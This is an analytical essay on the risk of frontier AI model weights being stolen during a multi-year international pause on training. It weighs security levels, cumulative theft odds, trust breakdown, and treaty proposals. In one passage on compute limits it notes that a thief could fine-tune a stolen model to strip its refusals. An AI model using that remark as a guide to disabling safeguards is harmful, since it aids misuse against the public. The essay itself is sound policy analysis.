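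A longer theft gives the laboratory more chances to notice. If the laboratory had a 5% chance of discovering the thief each month (an invented figure), the thief would have a 98% chance of finishing a 12-day theft undetected but only a 14% chance of finishing one that took 38 months. By slowing theft, egress limits would also give the laboratory more chances to detect it during a pause.

### How the risk adds up

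Protection that seems good over two years may be poor over ten. A participant in an online debate informally proposed that security is adequate if a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years, a standard they consider roughly equivalent to SL5.

If a laboratory has a 90% chance of preventing theft of its weights in each two-year period, its chance of doing so throughout a ten-year pause is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80%, it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore between 41% and 67% over ten years, compared with between 15% and 28% over three.

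This calculation assumes that the periods are independent and that the chance stays the same. But a laboratory that has resisted theft for four years may have better defences than anybody knew, which would make it safer in the fifth. In an extreme case, there might be a 20% chance that the laboratory has a flaw that always lets the thief in within two years, and an 80% chance that nobody can ever get in. The risk would then be 20% over two years and also 20% over ten. If the only complication is that we don't know how good the laboratory's unchanging defences are, the ten-year risk for the 80% standard lies between 20% and 67%.

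The risk is also higher because an attacker who fails once has learned something about the defences, may still have access to part of the system, and can try a different route. Nor can the laboratory be sure that it has gone four years without a theft, because a successful thief may have left no trace.

The risk of theft also depends on how many organisations hold frontier weights. If three laboratories each met the proposed standard and faced independent attacks, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be between 79% and 96%. The true risk is probably lower, because even the most capable states can run only a few top-priority operations and may not attack all three laboratories with full force. The attacks might also depend on the same software flaw, in which case thefts would tend to happen together.

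On the other hand, a thief who wants any frontier model, rather than a particular one, can target the holder with the worst security. Ladish gives the example of the American F-35 fighter plane. Many companies worked on it, and Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used that access to reach others. He concludes that fewer holders would be easier to protect, but he also worries about giving a government sole control of such a powerful technology.

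A participant in the online debate with experience of high-security work raised a more basic objection, that no laboratory could meet the proposed standard, at least for a file in use. They argued that RAND's measures leave out several ordinary spying techniques, and that organisations would refuse to isolate their networks or restrict their suppliers as strictly as SL5 requires. In the participant's experience, organisations that ask for very high security reject the necessary measures, adopt something weaker and pretend it is equivalent.

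If the objection is right, the 41% and 67% figures are too low, perhaps by a lot. Some of RAND's experts agreed with it, though others did not. The stronger part of the objection today is probably the claim that laboratories would refuse the measures, since companies that compete on speed have an obvious reason to refuse, though a pause could change that.

### How a pause could improve security

The halts of 2026 suggest that laboratories use the time to work on security. OpenAI tightened its test environments, network access and permissions while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also searched for flaws during its September halt, and Anthropic's delay is another example.

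A longer pause would free many more people to work on security. Engineers who build training systems may not be security specialists, but they know where the weights go and which connections the laboratory could remove. This helps because every extra program, supplier and connection gives an attacker another possible way in. A laboratory that only runs a finished model also needs much less software than one that constantly trains new ones. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called radically simplifying training systems an open problem, and a pause on training would make it less urgent.

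Some security measures would also disrupt less work during a pause. The SL5 draft requires each enclave to stay in one facility, which could rule out training a model across several distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a major unsolved problem, but it hardly matters if nobody is training a frontier model. The ban on writing new code inside an enclave would hinder a laboratory less if it had stopped large experiments.

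During a race, a company that accepts such restrictions may fall behind the others. Ladish guessed that SL5 could cost about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put a careful company at a serious disadvantage. If all companies stopped training, each would save money that it could spend on security, and none would lose its place by working more slowly. This argument is much weaker if only one company halts voluntarily, since its competitors would keep improving their products.

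Staff might also accept strict rules more readily during a pause. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to a secure site in rural North Dakota. If the pause also covered start-ups, engineers couldn't leave to train a frontier model elsewhere. Most would not have to move anyway, because SL5 rules, as Nevo explained, would apply only to the small groups who need direct access to a frontier model's weights.

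A pause also gives companies time to vet those groups. A standard US government background check can take months or even years, which Thiergart considers too slow for the AI industry. The delay would be less of a problem during a pause, when companies are not rushing to finish new models. However, according to AI Frontiers, nearly half of the leading AI researchers come originally from China by some measures, and American investigators may be unable to complete checks on many of them.

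The laboratory could also keep fewer copies of its weights. RAND lists five settings in which weights have to be protected: training, research, internal use, public service, and customers' own machines. A pause would largely end training and could reduce research. The laboratory could then move the remaining copies into a few enclaves. But if it continued to serve the public, it would still need many copies in data centres connected to the internet.

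A pause of several years is long enough to build secure facilities and develop chips with better security features. Laboratories need to involve chip designers early, because these features take years to develop. If the pause also stopped AI chip production, laboratories might have to keep using older chips without them.

### When protection improves faster than attackers

All these opportunities would lower the risk only if defences improved enough to outweigh any improvement in the attackers. The next table shows how much this matters. The rates are illustrations, and the calculation again treats the periods as independent:

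| Chance of theft in each two-year period | Total after 2 years | Total after 4 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 20% every time | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 20%, then half as much each time | 20% | 28% | 34% |
| 50%, then 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% | 50% | 60% | 67% |

If the chance of theft halves every two years, the total risk levels off at about 35%. If the chance stays the same, theft eventually becomes almost certain. In the last row, a laboratory begins with poor security and improves it quickly, but after ten years its total risk is the same as that of a laboratory whose chance of theft stayed at 20% throughout. Later improvements cannot undo an early theft, so the defences in place when the pause begins strongly affect the total risk.

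The risk would keep falling only if laboratories spent the freed time and money on security. They might instead dismiss staff, pay investors or develop new products. Ladish thinks market incentives could take companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5. An industry-wide pause would remove the fear of falling behind, but by itself it would not give a company a reason to pay for protection it may never need.

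The attackers also have to improve more slowly than the defences. OpenAI expects better models to help both attackers and defenders, so the laboratories would keep their current head start only if the pause also stopped the development of open-weight models.

Attackers could put more effort into stealing weights even if their tools did not improve. Suppose a laboratory at SL3 faces standard state operations and uses two years of a pause to reach SL4. The laboratory would still be one level short if a state had made the weights a top priority by then, which seems quite likely when development of substitutes is frozen for years. Criminals are less able to increase their effort, so a pause that leads to better security would probably reduce the risk from them.

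Security improvements also have to reach every copy of the weights and every holder. If two laboratories build enclaves and a third does not, a thief can steal from the third. The laboratories would also have to find and remove intruders who were already in their systems when the pause began.

Measuring the improvement would be difficult. Companies hire specialists to attack their systems, but Ladish points out that states have more skilled attackers and can use methods that these specialists legally can't, like placing spies in the company or threatening its staff. He thinks government agencies would have to help with the tests. Without realistic tests, nobody would know which row of the table was closest to the truth.

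## What one successful theft would do to a pause

During a pause of several years, somebody may well steal a frontier model despite better security. The effect on the pause would depend largely on who finds out. If only the thief knows, the other parties carry on as before. If they suspect a theft but can't prove it, they may stop trusting the agreement. If the weights leak publicly, everyone can learn of the theft and download the model.

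### A theft that only the thief knows about

If two states have agreed to stop training and one secretly copies the other's best model, the thief learns exactly how good that model is. The victim doesn't know about the theft, so it has no new fear and no reason to leave the pause.

The thief has good reasons to keep the theft secret. Publishing the model or selling access to it would reveal the theft, and Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects exposure to harm the thief diplomatically. Laboratories would also tighten their security, so the thief might get only one chance, though Banerjee would not be surprised if there were many, because security is hard. During a pause, exposure might also end the agreement that stops the rival from building a better model.

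The thief might keep the copy as insurance in case the agreement collapses, or use it for espionage. Neither produces a stronger model, so the pause would still do most of what its supporters want. But the thief might also start a covert project from the stolen model, and the victim would go on pausing, believing its lead was intact.

Some people think that this temptation is too strong for any pause to last. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, who argues that a state gets little out of a weapon of mass destruction unless others know about it, whereas a hidden AI model can do useful work every day. The argument applies well to stolen weights but is less convincing for a secret training programme, which is much harder to hide.

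The laboratory may discover the theft before any government does, and it may not want to tell anyone, because the news would hurt its reputation and share price. If it tells only its own government, that government can prepare quietly while the other parties know nothing. But the thief may notice the preparations and wonder whether its rival is about to leave the pause.

### A theft that somebody suspects but can't prove

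A laboratory might find an unexplained transfer of data, or notice that a foreign model answers certain questions just as its own does, but neither would prove a theft. The laboratory's government might have better evidence from a spy but be unable to publish it without exposing the spy. The accused state would deny the theft whether or not it was guilty. In a similar dispute over distillation in 2026, US agencies published detailed allegations and China called them groundless.

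False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and that the laboratory's monitoring raises an alarm in 60% of the years with a theft and 20% of the years without one. In 100 such years there would be 6 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so after an alarm the chance of a theft would be 25%. If the victim's government thinks that ignoring a real theft is three times as bad as ending the pause for nothing, then at 25% leaving the pause and staying in it are equally good choices. A government with a greater fear of being overtaken would leave, even though three out of four alarms are false, so the agreement could collapse over a theft that never happened.

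Officials would also judge the evidence by what they already believed about the rival. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China is behind in foundation models and hardware, and therefore gains by slowing others while it tries to speed up. Anyone who holds this view would take a suspected theft as confirmation that China never meant to pause.

The victim would fear much more than the loss of a trade secret. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that China would probably put stolen models to military use, since its armed forces already use American open-source ones. It adds that a stolen model could strengthen Chinese hacking of critical infrastructure and help China reach lasting technological parity. A victim that only suspects a theft would have to plan for all of this without knowing whether any of it was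 happening.

The accused state, especially if it was innocent, might conclude that its rival was looking for an excuse to leave the pause. It might then start preparing to resume training, and the rival could take those preparations as further evidence of bad faith. This could happen even if the real thief was a criminal group that neither government controls.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a mathematical paper that models firms deciding whether to stop racing towards a disaster. In an equilibrium, no firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms might all stop at once or all race, and either outcome is stable. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race for ever falls rapidly towards zero. A suspected theft could push two states from intermediate trust to low trust,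 where stopping is no longer stable.

More transparency would not necessarily help. In the paper, faster detection means that a firm loses less by waiting to confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which everyone stops early, and only a further increase restores it. The result concerns firms that have not stopped yet, so it applies only loosely to states already in a pause, but it suggests that a few weak checks might be no better than none after a suspected theft.

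### A public leak

A public leak makes the theft known to everyone. Every state, company and criminal group can then download the model, including rivals that never tried to steal it. If a state stole the weights for its own use and they later leaked, it would lose the advantage it had gained over everyone except the victim.

The leading powers might stay in the pause after one theft. They would now have equally good models, and neither would have a new reason to think the other was secretly ahead. A state that had accepted the pause while several months behind would have caught up. The victim would lose the most, because its government would have lost its lead and given up the chance to build a new one.

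The pressure on the pause would come mainly from misuse of the stolen model. Network defenders would have no better model than the attackers until the pause ended. After the first serious attack, companies and officials would probably ask to train a stronger model for defence, and it would be hard to let one country do this without letting the others.

A leak would also give more states a frontier model to start from. Suppose ten states outside the agreement have enough chips for serious training, and a leak raises each one's chance of starting a dangerous project from 0.5% to 2% a year. Over five years, the chance that at least one starts would rise from 22% to 64%. The real numbers are unknown and may be much lower, since few states have that many chips, but a leak would still make a pause between two countries harder to keep.

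People would still argue about who was responsible. A leak by an idealistic employee might look the same, at least at first, as one by a state that wanted to wipe out a rival's lead. Suspicion could therefore do as much damage as it would if the theft were unproven.

### Levin's example of a theft in a race

Trevor Levin (tlevin on the forum LessWrong) gives an example of how a theft affects two rivals. In it, company or country X has an AI agent that can automate 90% of the tasks in AI research. At full speed, X could use the agent to train a much better model in 4 months, then use that model to train a superintelligence in another 4. Its rival Y has a fifth of the computing power and would need 20 months for each step. Y has obtained the agent's weights, and X knows it. Without them, Y would have needed about 18 months to build a similar agent (with an 80% range of 12 to 24 months).

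On the central figures, X wins easily, taking 8 months to Y's 40, but neither side knows these figures. X's 80% range is 2 to 8 months for one of its own steps and 5 to 80 months for one of Y's. Y's 80% range is 10 to 40 months for one of its own steps and 1 to 16 months for one of X's.

tlevin measures X's safe time by the shortest time that Y might plausibly take. After the theft, this is 5 months, less than the 8 that X itself expects to need. Without the theft, Y would first have to build a similar agent, which would take at least 12 months, so X would have 17. Eight months of work takes 16 months at half speed. X could therefore spend about half of its computing power on safety research, and would have time to negotiate with Y.

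tlevin uses the ranges a little loosely, defining them for one step and then applying them to the whole route, which has two. If each range covers one step, and Y completes both steps as fast as the range allows, Y needs 10 months after a theft and 22 without one. X is then better off in both cases, but still loses 12 months to the theft.

tlevin also says that X and Y would both think it easily possible for Y to win. That seems somewhat too strong. If each range is the middle 80% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, if both steps go equally fast or slowly, and if the errors about X and Y are unrelated, each side would give Y about a 9% chance of finishing first. Then again, a 9% chance of losing to a rival with superintelligence might be quite enough to make X hurry.

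### The same example with X paused

In a race, X can respond to the theft by speeding up. If X has paused and Y has not, only Y's clock is running. X needs 8 months to reach superintelligence after it resumes, so the longest pause it can afford is Y's total time minus 8 months:

| How fast Y is | Longest pause without a theft | Longest pause after a theft on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's count (5 months for the whole route) | 9 months | None: X is already 3 months too late |
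| Both steps at the fast end of the range (10 months) | 14 months | 2 months |
| Central estimates (40 months) | 50 months | 32 months |

Y takes 12 months to build a similar agent in the first two rows, which is the short end of the range, and 18 months in the last row. If X's own steps took 8 months each instead of 4, every figure would be 8 months shorter.

A theft does the most harm here if X doesn't know about it. On the central estimates, X might plan a 36-month pause and would expect to finish in month 44, with Y finishing in month 58. If Y had secretly taken the weights on the first day, Y would finish in month 40, four months before X. If X had known about the theft, it could have resumed by month 32 and finished no later than Y.

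All of this assumes that only X has paused. If Y has also promised to pause, it has to hide its project and can use only some of its chips. With a tenth of them, each step would take 200 months, so Y would need more than 33 years even with the stolen model. Without the model, it would need another 15 years to build a similar one. The theft saves a covert project far more time than it saves an open one, but Y would still be so far from its goal that X has no need to rush. Better methods would shorten all these times.

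Under some kinds of slowdown, the covert project could be much faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's plan because chips and forbidden software techniques would pile up while the agreement lasted. Companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could start using all of them almost at once. Forethought warns that a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. If that is right, the table's estimates in months are of little use. A stolen frontier model would also give more groups a starting point for such a project, although they would still need the chips.

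### Whether access to each other's models calms rivals

The example comes from a reply to habryka, another forum user, who is unsure whether protecting weights makes a race better or worse. He suspects the best arrangement is one in which major nations can access each other's models.

His main argument is that uncertainty can push two rivals to keep investing more even when they are equal. Each may see a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, each invests more to be safe, sees the other do the same, and invests more again. They could settle at a lower level of investment if each could check the other's strength, as nuclear powers do when they count each other's warheads.

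He also argues that a state has less reason to sprint if its rivals can catch up almost immediately by stealing the result. He considers this benefit smaller than that of being able to check.

tlevin objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a state any warheads, but access to a rival's model does give it the model. Warheads also help very little with making more warheads, whereas a model can do much of the research for its successor. And once a state has several thousand warheads, a few more hardly matter. With AI, a state that obtained a strong model and then failed to improve it might fear that its rival would gain a huge advantage.

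tlevin adds that companies probably underestimate how close their rivals are to superintelligence, so an accurate look might alarm them. Habryka replies that people could just as easily overestimate it, and mentions how governments first underreacted to COVID and then overreacted. He accepts that spreading models which can do AI research is very scary. But he expects computing power to matter more than weights, and in that case a stolen copy would not make the two sides equal.

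Another commenter in the thread considers the theft from the leading government's perspective. A nearly human-level model would help a thief train cheaper models, improve its drones and factories, and perhaps develop biological weapons. The commenter doubts that any government would accept such a theft to give a rival a more accurate estimate of its progress.

Habryka's main argument is in one respect stronger when applied to a pause. During a race, a stolen model shows only what the rival had on the day of the theft, and that information soon goes out of date. If both sides keep to a pause, what one side learns by stealing the rival's best model once stays accurate for years.

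In a pause, each side mostly wants to know whether the other is hiding a better model, and a stolen copy of the known model can't show that. A thief that found the model weaker than expected might relax, or might suspect that a stronger one was hidden elsewhere. A secret theft also informs only the thief. The victim still has to guess what the thief has, and if it learns of the theft, it has more to worry about than before.

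The argument about catching up applies better to a pause. A state that expects spies to steal its next model within weeks gains less from breaking the pause to build it. The prospect of theft would not deter a state that believed superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage within days, because nobody could steal the model in time.

States might get much of the benefit without giving up the weights. One suggestion in the thread is to let every party query the others' models through an online service. Habryka answers that it would be hard to tell whether the service used the owner's strongest model, or whether the owner had deliberately weakened the model. tlevin hopes that new software for outside testing will solve this, while habryka expects such testing to be hard to do without leaking information. Each side may also already learn enough through ordinary espionage, since a spy can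 report on a model without copying it.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI Futures Project's plan would make laboratories publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in frontier training. They would keep their weights and some of their data secret. The plan would reduce the uncertainty that habryka worries about, but weights would be among the few secrets left to steal.

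The AI 2040 plan would make several companies in several countries about equally capable, and the United States might refuse it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the access and time the plan gives China would make it unacceptable in Washington. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. A successful theft would upset whichever bargain the two sides had reached by giving China something American negotiators had refused to give. The agreement might then suit China better, but the United States would have more reason to leave.

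### Whether better security makes states race

The opposite worry is that good security encourages racing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that if the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, the winner's lead won't last long. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so both sides have more reason to race. The post does not claim that security does more harm than good overall, or even that this effect is likely.

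Jordan, writing on the same forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, investors could not profit from building one, so only a well-funded group that saw it as philanthropy would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AI as capable as humans could dominate everyone else, which would create a huge incentive to race. The real world lies between these extremes, so each improvement in security might make racing somewhat more attractive.

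This reasoning is sound, but the effect may be small. Companies have spent billions on frontier models that a capable state could probably steal, so the risk of theft has evidently not deterred them.

One commenter in the LessWrong thread thinks the useful question is when laboratories will have extreme security, since they will probably get it eventually. In the commenter's scenario, a laboratory with weak security builds a model for commercial reasons that makes AI research ten times as fast, and the danger of theft hardly slows the laboratory down. China steals the model immediately, and the US government then locks down the laboratory. Later models are secure, but China's research is now much faster too, so the United States races to build AI far smarter than humans to stay ahead. If the laboratory had been secure from the start, the United States would have had a larger lead, a better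 negotiating position and probably more time to wait.

Habryka thinks the lockdown is unlikely to work. He believes almost no modern computer system is secure against states, especially if it is online or thousands of people need access to it. If he is right, the thefts would continue after the lockdown, and neither side could build a secure lead.

The commenter also considers whether a laboratory without good security will have to pause while it builds some. He or she is sceptical, particularly if AI advances quickly, and thinks such a pause might come at the wrong time. Anthropic's delay in autumn 2026 shows that a company may stop for this reason, at least for some weeks.

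Better security would make cheating on an international pause more rewarding, because a state could protect whatever it secretly built from theft. It would also make cheating slower, because the state would find it harder to steal a good model to start from. For a state that is behind, the slowdown probably outweighs the added reward, because a covert project with few chips saves years by starting from a stolen frontier model. For a state that already has the best model, only the reward changes. Good security at the leading laboratory could therefore make the other parties more suspicious of the leader, unless the leader also accepted checks on what it was doing.

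A lockdown and sprint is also more dangerous after a pause than during a race, because the victim would have spare chips, rested teams and possibly years of unused ideas, and could start at once.

### How long a slowdown might hold

People involved in the AI Futures Project have estimated the main risks to its plan. One of them thinks there is about a 50% chance that an international slowdown will break down or degrade significantly within ten years. A colleague puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20% over the same period. Both figures are personal judgments. The colleague thinks being overtaken would turn out slightly worse than a breakdown, but considers breakdown the larger danger because it is more likely.

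The two dangers overlap, since the discovery of a covert project could cause the agreement to break down. The chance of at least one is between 50% and 70%. If the risks were the same every year, a three-year agreement would have about a 19% chance of breaking down and a 6% chance of being overtaken by a covert project. The 6% figure is probably too high for a short pause, because a covert project needs time to grow.

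Neither figure isolates the chance that a theft ends the agreement. The colleague has also estimated how much progress would leak to covert projects if laboratories published nearly all their research. By this estimate, half of all progress would come from better ideas and data, and 67% of that would leak. The other half would come from using more computing power in training. A thief can obtain that progress by stealing the finished weights, and 10% of it would leak. In total, covert projects could use about 38% of all progress, with only 5 percentage points coming from stolen weights. If laboratories guarded their research as tightly as possible, the total would be 7%, almost none of it from weights.

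By this count, weight theft plays a small part in the danger from covert projects. But an average can be misleading, because a thief who gets the file has the whole model. A 10% leak might mean a 90% chance that nothing happens and a 10% chance that a covert project gets the best model in the world. The estimate also leaves out theft's effect on trust, which seems more important to whether the agreement breaks down. A theft could wreck an agreement if the victim finds out, even if the thief never uses the model.

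Others are more pessimistic. In the conversation mentioned earlier, antra doubts that states could restrict the training of new AI systems for more than three or four years before one defected. The AI Futures figure implies a 24% chance of breakdown within four years, but the two estimates are not directly comparable because an agreement may survive one defection. A commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* reads the plan as predicting that the treaty will eventually fall apart, which fits the 50% figure if the risk continues after the tenth year.

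### What the other parties could do

The victim could resume training. In a one-sided halt it may have to, but seldom immediately. On the central figures in Levin's example, X could wait up to 32 months. Resuming is a worse choice if Y is hiding its project during an international pause. It would end the pause, so Y would no longer have to hide and could use all its chips. In the earlier illustration, Y's remaining time would fall from more than 33 years to 40 months. X would still be ahead, but it would have started a race against a threat that had been decades away.

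The AI Futures Project has tried to make a return to racing less dangerous. Under its plan, if the agreement broke down, the chips that each side had added since the agreement would be destroyed, for example through kill switches controlled by the rival. Both sides would then race with fewer chips. But the thief would still have the stolen weights, so the victim could not regain its old lead.

Lowering the caps on computing power might restore some of the lost time without ending the pause. In Levin's example, the theft cuts Y's route from 58 months to 40, and taking away 31% of Y's chips would bring it back to 58. On the cautious figures, where the route falls from 22 months to 10, the cut would have to be about 55%. This works only for chips that inspectors know about, and a covert project by definition has chips they don't know about. The thief would also have to agree, and might do so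 if the alternative was the end of the pause. After a public leak, lower caps would probably be the most useful response, because everyone would have the model and would differ mainly in how many chips they could run it on.

The victim could retaliate with prosecutions, sanctions or an end to chip exports. It could also try to steal from the thief or sabotage its data centres, and some strategists expect states to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening such sabotage. Punishment can make the next theft less attractive, but it can't recover the stolen copy. Sabotaging the wrong state could end the pause. If the theft is only suspected, it would be better to demand an inspection first and retaliate if the accused state refuses. But an innocent state might also refuse, to keep inspectors from seeing its own secrets.

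The victim might also tolerate the theft. States put up with a great deal of espionage, and a thief that only runs the model has not broken a ban on training. The victim could protest in private, improve its security and watch the thief's data centres for signs of a covert project. This would preserve the pause, and it makes most sense if the thief has few chips or already had a nearly equal model. However, other states could learn that they can steal weights without being punished.

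To avoid that, the victim could offer the thief legal access to the model in return for inspections of every machine that runs it. This would resemble the arrangement habryka favours, and the victim would at least know where the copies were. But a thief with a covert project could accept the offer and keep one copy hidden.

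## Which terms of a pause raise or lower the incentive to steal

Negotiators can make theft less attractive before anyone tries it. In symbols, a thief's expected gain is roughly

p·V − q·L − C

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the copy, q is the chance of getting caught, L is what the thief loses if caught, and C is the cost of trying. Strong security lowers p and raises C, for instance, while a harsh penalty raises L.

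### Three proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, has published a draft treaty with detailed commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban large training runs and most research that makes AI more capable, possibly for decades, but existing models would stay in use.

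Plan A, the slowdown in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario, would allow more progress. The United States and China would agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities, raise it together and make the resulting models available to everyone, according to *Introducing Plan A*. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising the ceiling for some years, with models about as capable as the most brilliant humans.

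A deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires no treaty. Each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. This threat would not stop terrorists, so states would also track advanced chips and protect weights from terrorists and other rogue actors.

| Term | MIRI draft | Plan A | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hold back | The US, China and as many other states as possible | The US and China first, other states later | Great powers, out of fear of sabotage |
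| Whether laggards may catch up | Not through large training runs | Yes, up to the shared ceiling | Yes, short of a bid for dominance |
| Chips | Inspectors monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Nearly all chips go to jointly audited data centres | States track advanced chips and stop smuggling |
| Access to rivals' models | No right to it, though companies may sell it | Open to everyone | Not part of the scheme |
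| Security of weights | No specific duty | Strong enough to stop states | Strong enough to stop terrorists |
| What a thief risks | No penalty for the theft itself | Loss of newer chips if the deal collapses | Sabotage, if it uses the copy to seek dominance |

### Who must pause, and whether laggards may catch up

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Adding more states stops more substitutes from improving, so V rises. But L rises too, because more states then have an agreement to lose.

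The threat of losing membership can't deter a state outside the agreement, so the MIRI draft makes it hard for such a state to use stolen weights. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

If a pause lets laggards catch up, stolen weights lose most of their value for states with good laboratories. Plan A allows China to catch up by setting a shared ceiling. The MIRI draft prevents catching up because it bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Nobody could openly train a substitute for today's best models, so this kind of pause raises the value of existing weights most.

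A drawback of letting laggards catch up is that more organisations would then hold frontier weights. China might lose interest in stealing from an American laboratory, but a criminal group that wanted any frontier model would have more targets. If a laggard published its weights, anyone, including terrorists, could download them without stealing them. An agreement that allows catching up should therefore forbid publishing frontier weights and require good security from every laboratory that reaches the frontier.

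### Chips

Counting chips does little to prevent a theft, but it limits what the thief can do afterwards. The MIRI draft would give states 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) and open it to inspection.

The eight-chip H200 server in the earlier example would be within the limit, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to 8, but the server would not exceed that either. A model with five trillion weights would need more chips than either limit allows.

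A thief could also modify the model without breaking the rules on training. The draft requires no approval for runs below 10²² operations, about a week of computing on 16 H100 chips. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a thief could train a trillion-weight model on about 1.7 billion tokens within this limit, far more than is needed to remove its refusals.

A covert project needs many more chips, so it is easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

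A state could also run a stolen model alongside permitted work in a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that checking for new training is much easier than checking that an existing model is doing nothing dangerous. Under their draft, operators might have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to see whether the results match. The results probably would not match if a state had passed off a stolen model as one of its own. Under Plan A, data centres that serve customers could run only models on an approved list. Either rule would push the thief towards undeclared chips.

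Another option is to restrict the supply of chips heavily and put less effort into stopping better methods. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Thieves would have fewer chips to run stolen weights on, but the weights might stay valuable for much longer.

### Legal access to the best models

A state that can legally use its rival's best model gains less by stealing it. Under Plan A, anyone could buy computing time inside the data centres where companies develop frontier models, and run experiments on unfinished versions. The AI Futures Project also wants to limit how far companies' internal models can get ahead of the ones they release. That would leave fewer models that outsiders could get only by theft.

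Plan A would let customers use AI without the operator keeping a record of their requests, but only with models behind the frontier, and these would still refuse dangerous requests. An intelligence service that wanted to use a frontier model in secret would still have to steal one, since ordinary paid access would not give it secrecy either. Plan A could remove this motive by allowing private use of the best models, but that would also make misuse harder to detect.

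Giving a rival country access to a model can reduce what it would gain from stealing the weights, and can also deter it from trying. If the country's companies and ministries relied on the model, its government would have to consider that they might lose access after a theft.

### Security before the pause begins

Companies have too little reason to pay for the strongest security. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a war. The weakness doesn't reduce profits in peacetime, so the company that built the system bears little of the potential harm. Companies may also fear that spending on security will put them behind less careful competitors. An agreement could solve both problems by making strong security a condition for keeping frontier weights.

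Ideally, laboratories would meet this condition before the pause starts, because a theft is worth most on the first day. But the highest security level may not be achievable before 2028 or 2029. If states waited for it while training continued, thieves would have stronger and perhaps more dangerous models to steal. It seems better to start the pause as soon as states can agree on it, move unreleased models into isolated storage immediately, and set deadlines for the rest.

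The MIRI draft contains no specific duty to secure existing weights. It could also create new copies, because the coalition's technical body could demand the finished model from any permitted training run above 10²² operations. Most of these models would be weaker than today's frontier, so losing one would matter less. Under one article, the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, but under another, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A final treaty would have to settle which rule applies to weights.

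Plan A calls for security that can withstand attacks by states. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres where people are searched for USB drives and data leaves so slowly that copying the weights over the network would take decades. The plan's designers have suggested a limit of about 1 megabyte a second for research data centres. At that rate, a file would have to be several hundred terabytes to take decades to copy. A thief would have trouble using the whole limit, though, because users would bid for the capacity and everything sent out would go into a public database. The thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research data.

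Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), security conflicts with deterrence. The threat of sabotage works only if great powers can reach each other's data centres. A laboratory that kept states away from its weights would also be harder to sabotage by hacking, which would leave its rivals with more violent methods. But a rival that kept secret access to the laboratory's systems for sabotage might also be able to use it to steal the weights.

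### How to identify the thief

To punish a theft, the victim has to show that the weights were copied and who copied them. Investigators could compare the intruder's software, servers and working methods with those in earlier attacks, but a careful state could imitate another country's hackers or hire criminals. A defector or an intercepted message would be better evidence. If the thief lets outsiders use the copy, the victim could identify the copy using a secret phrase trained into the model.

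The MIRI draft would encourage defectors by requiring states to offer asylum or similar protection to people who report violations, and to their families. It would also void contracts that forbid such reports. Such reports could expose a covert project that used stolen weights. It is less clear whether someone who reported only the theft would qualify for protection, because the draft does not list theft as a violation.

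The draft also provides for inspections of suspicious sites. The accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. The thief could not remove a large data centre in a day, but could encrypt the weights or hide a drive at another site. Inspections are therefore more likely to find chips running a stolen model than the weights themselves.

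An inspection also needs the consent of every member of the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The council also decides on penalties by consensus. Its formal procedures would therefore constrain smaller states but probably not the two countries most capable of stealing weights.

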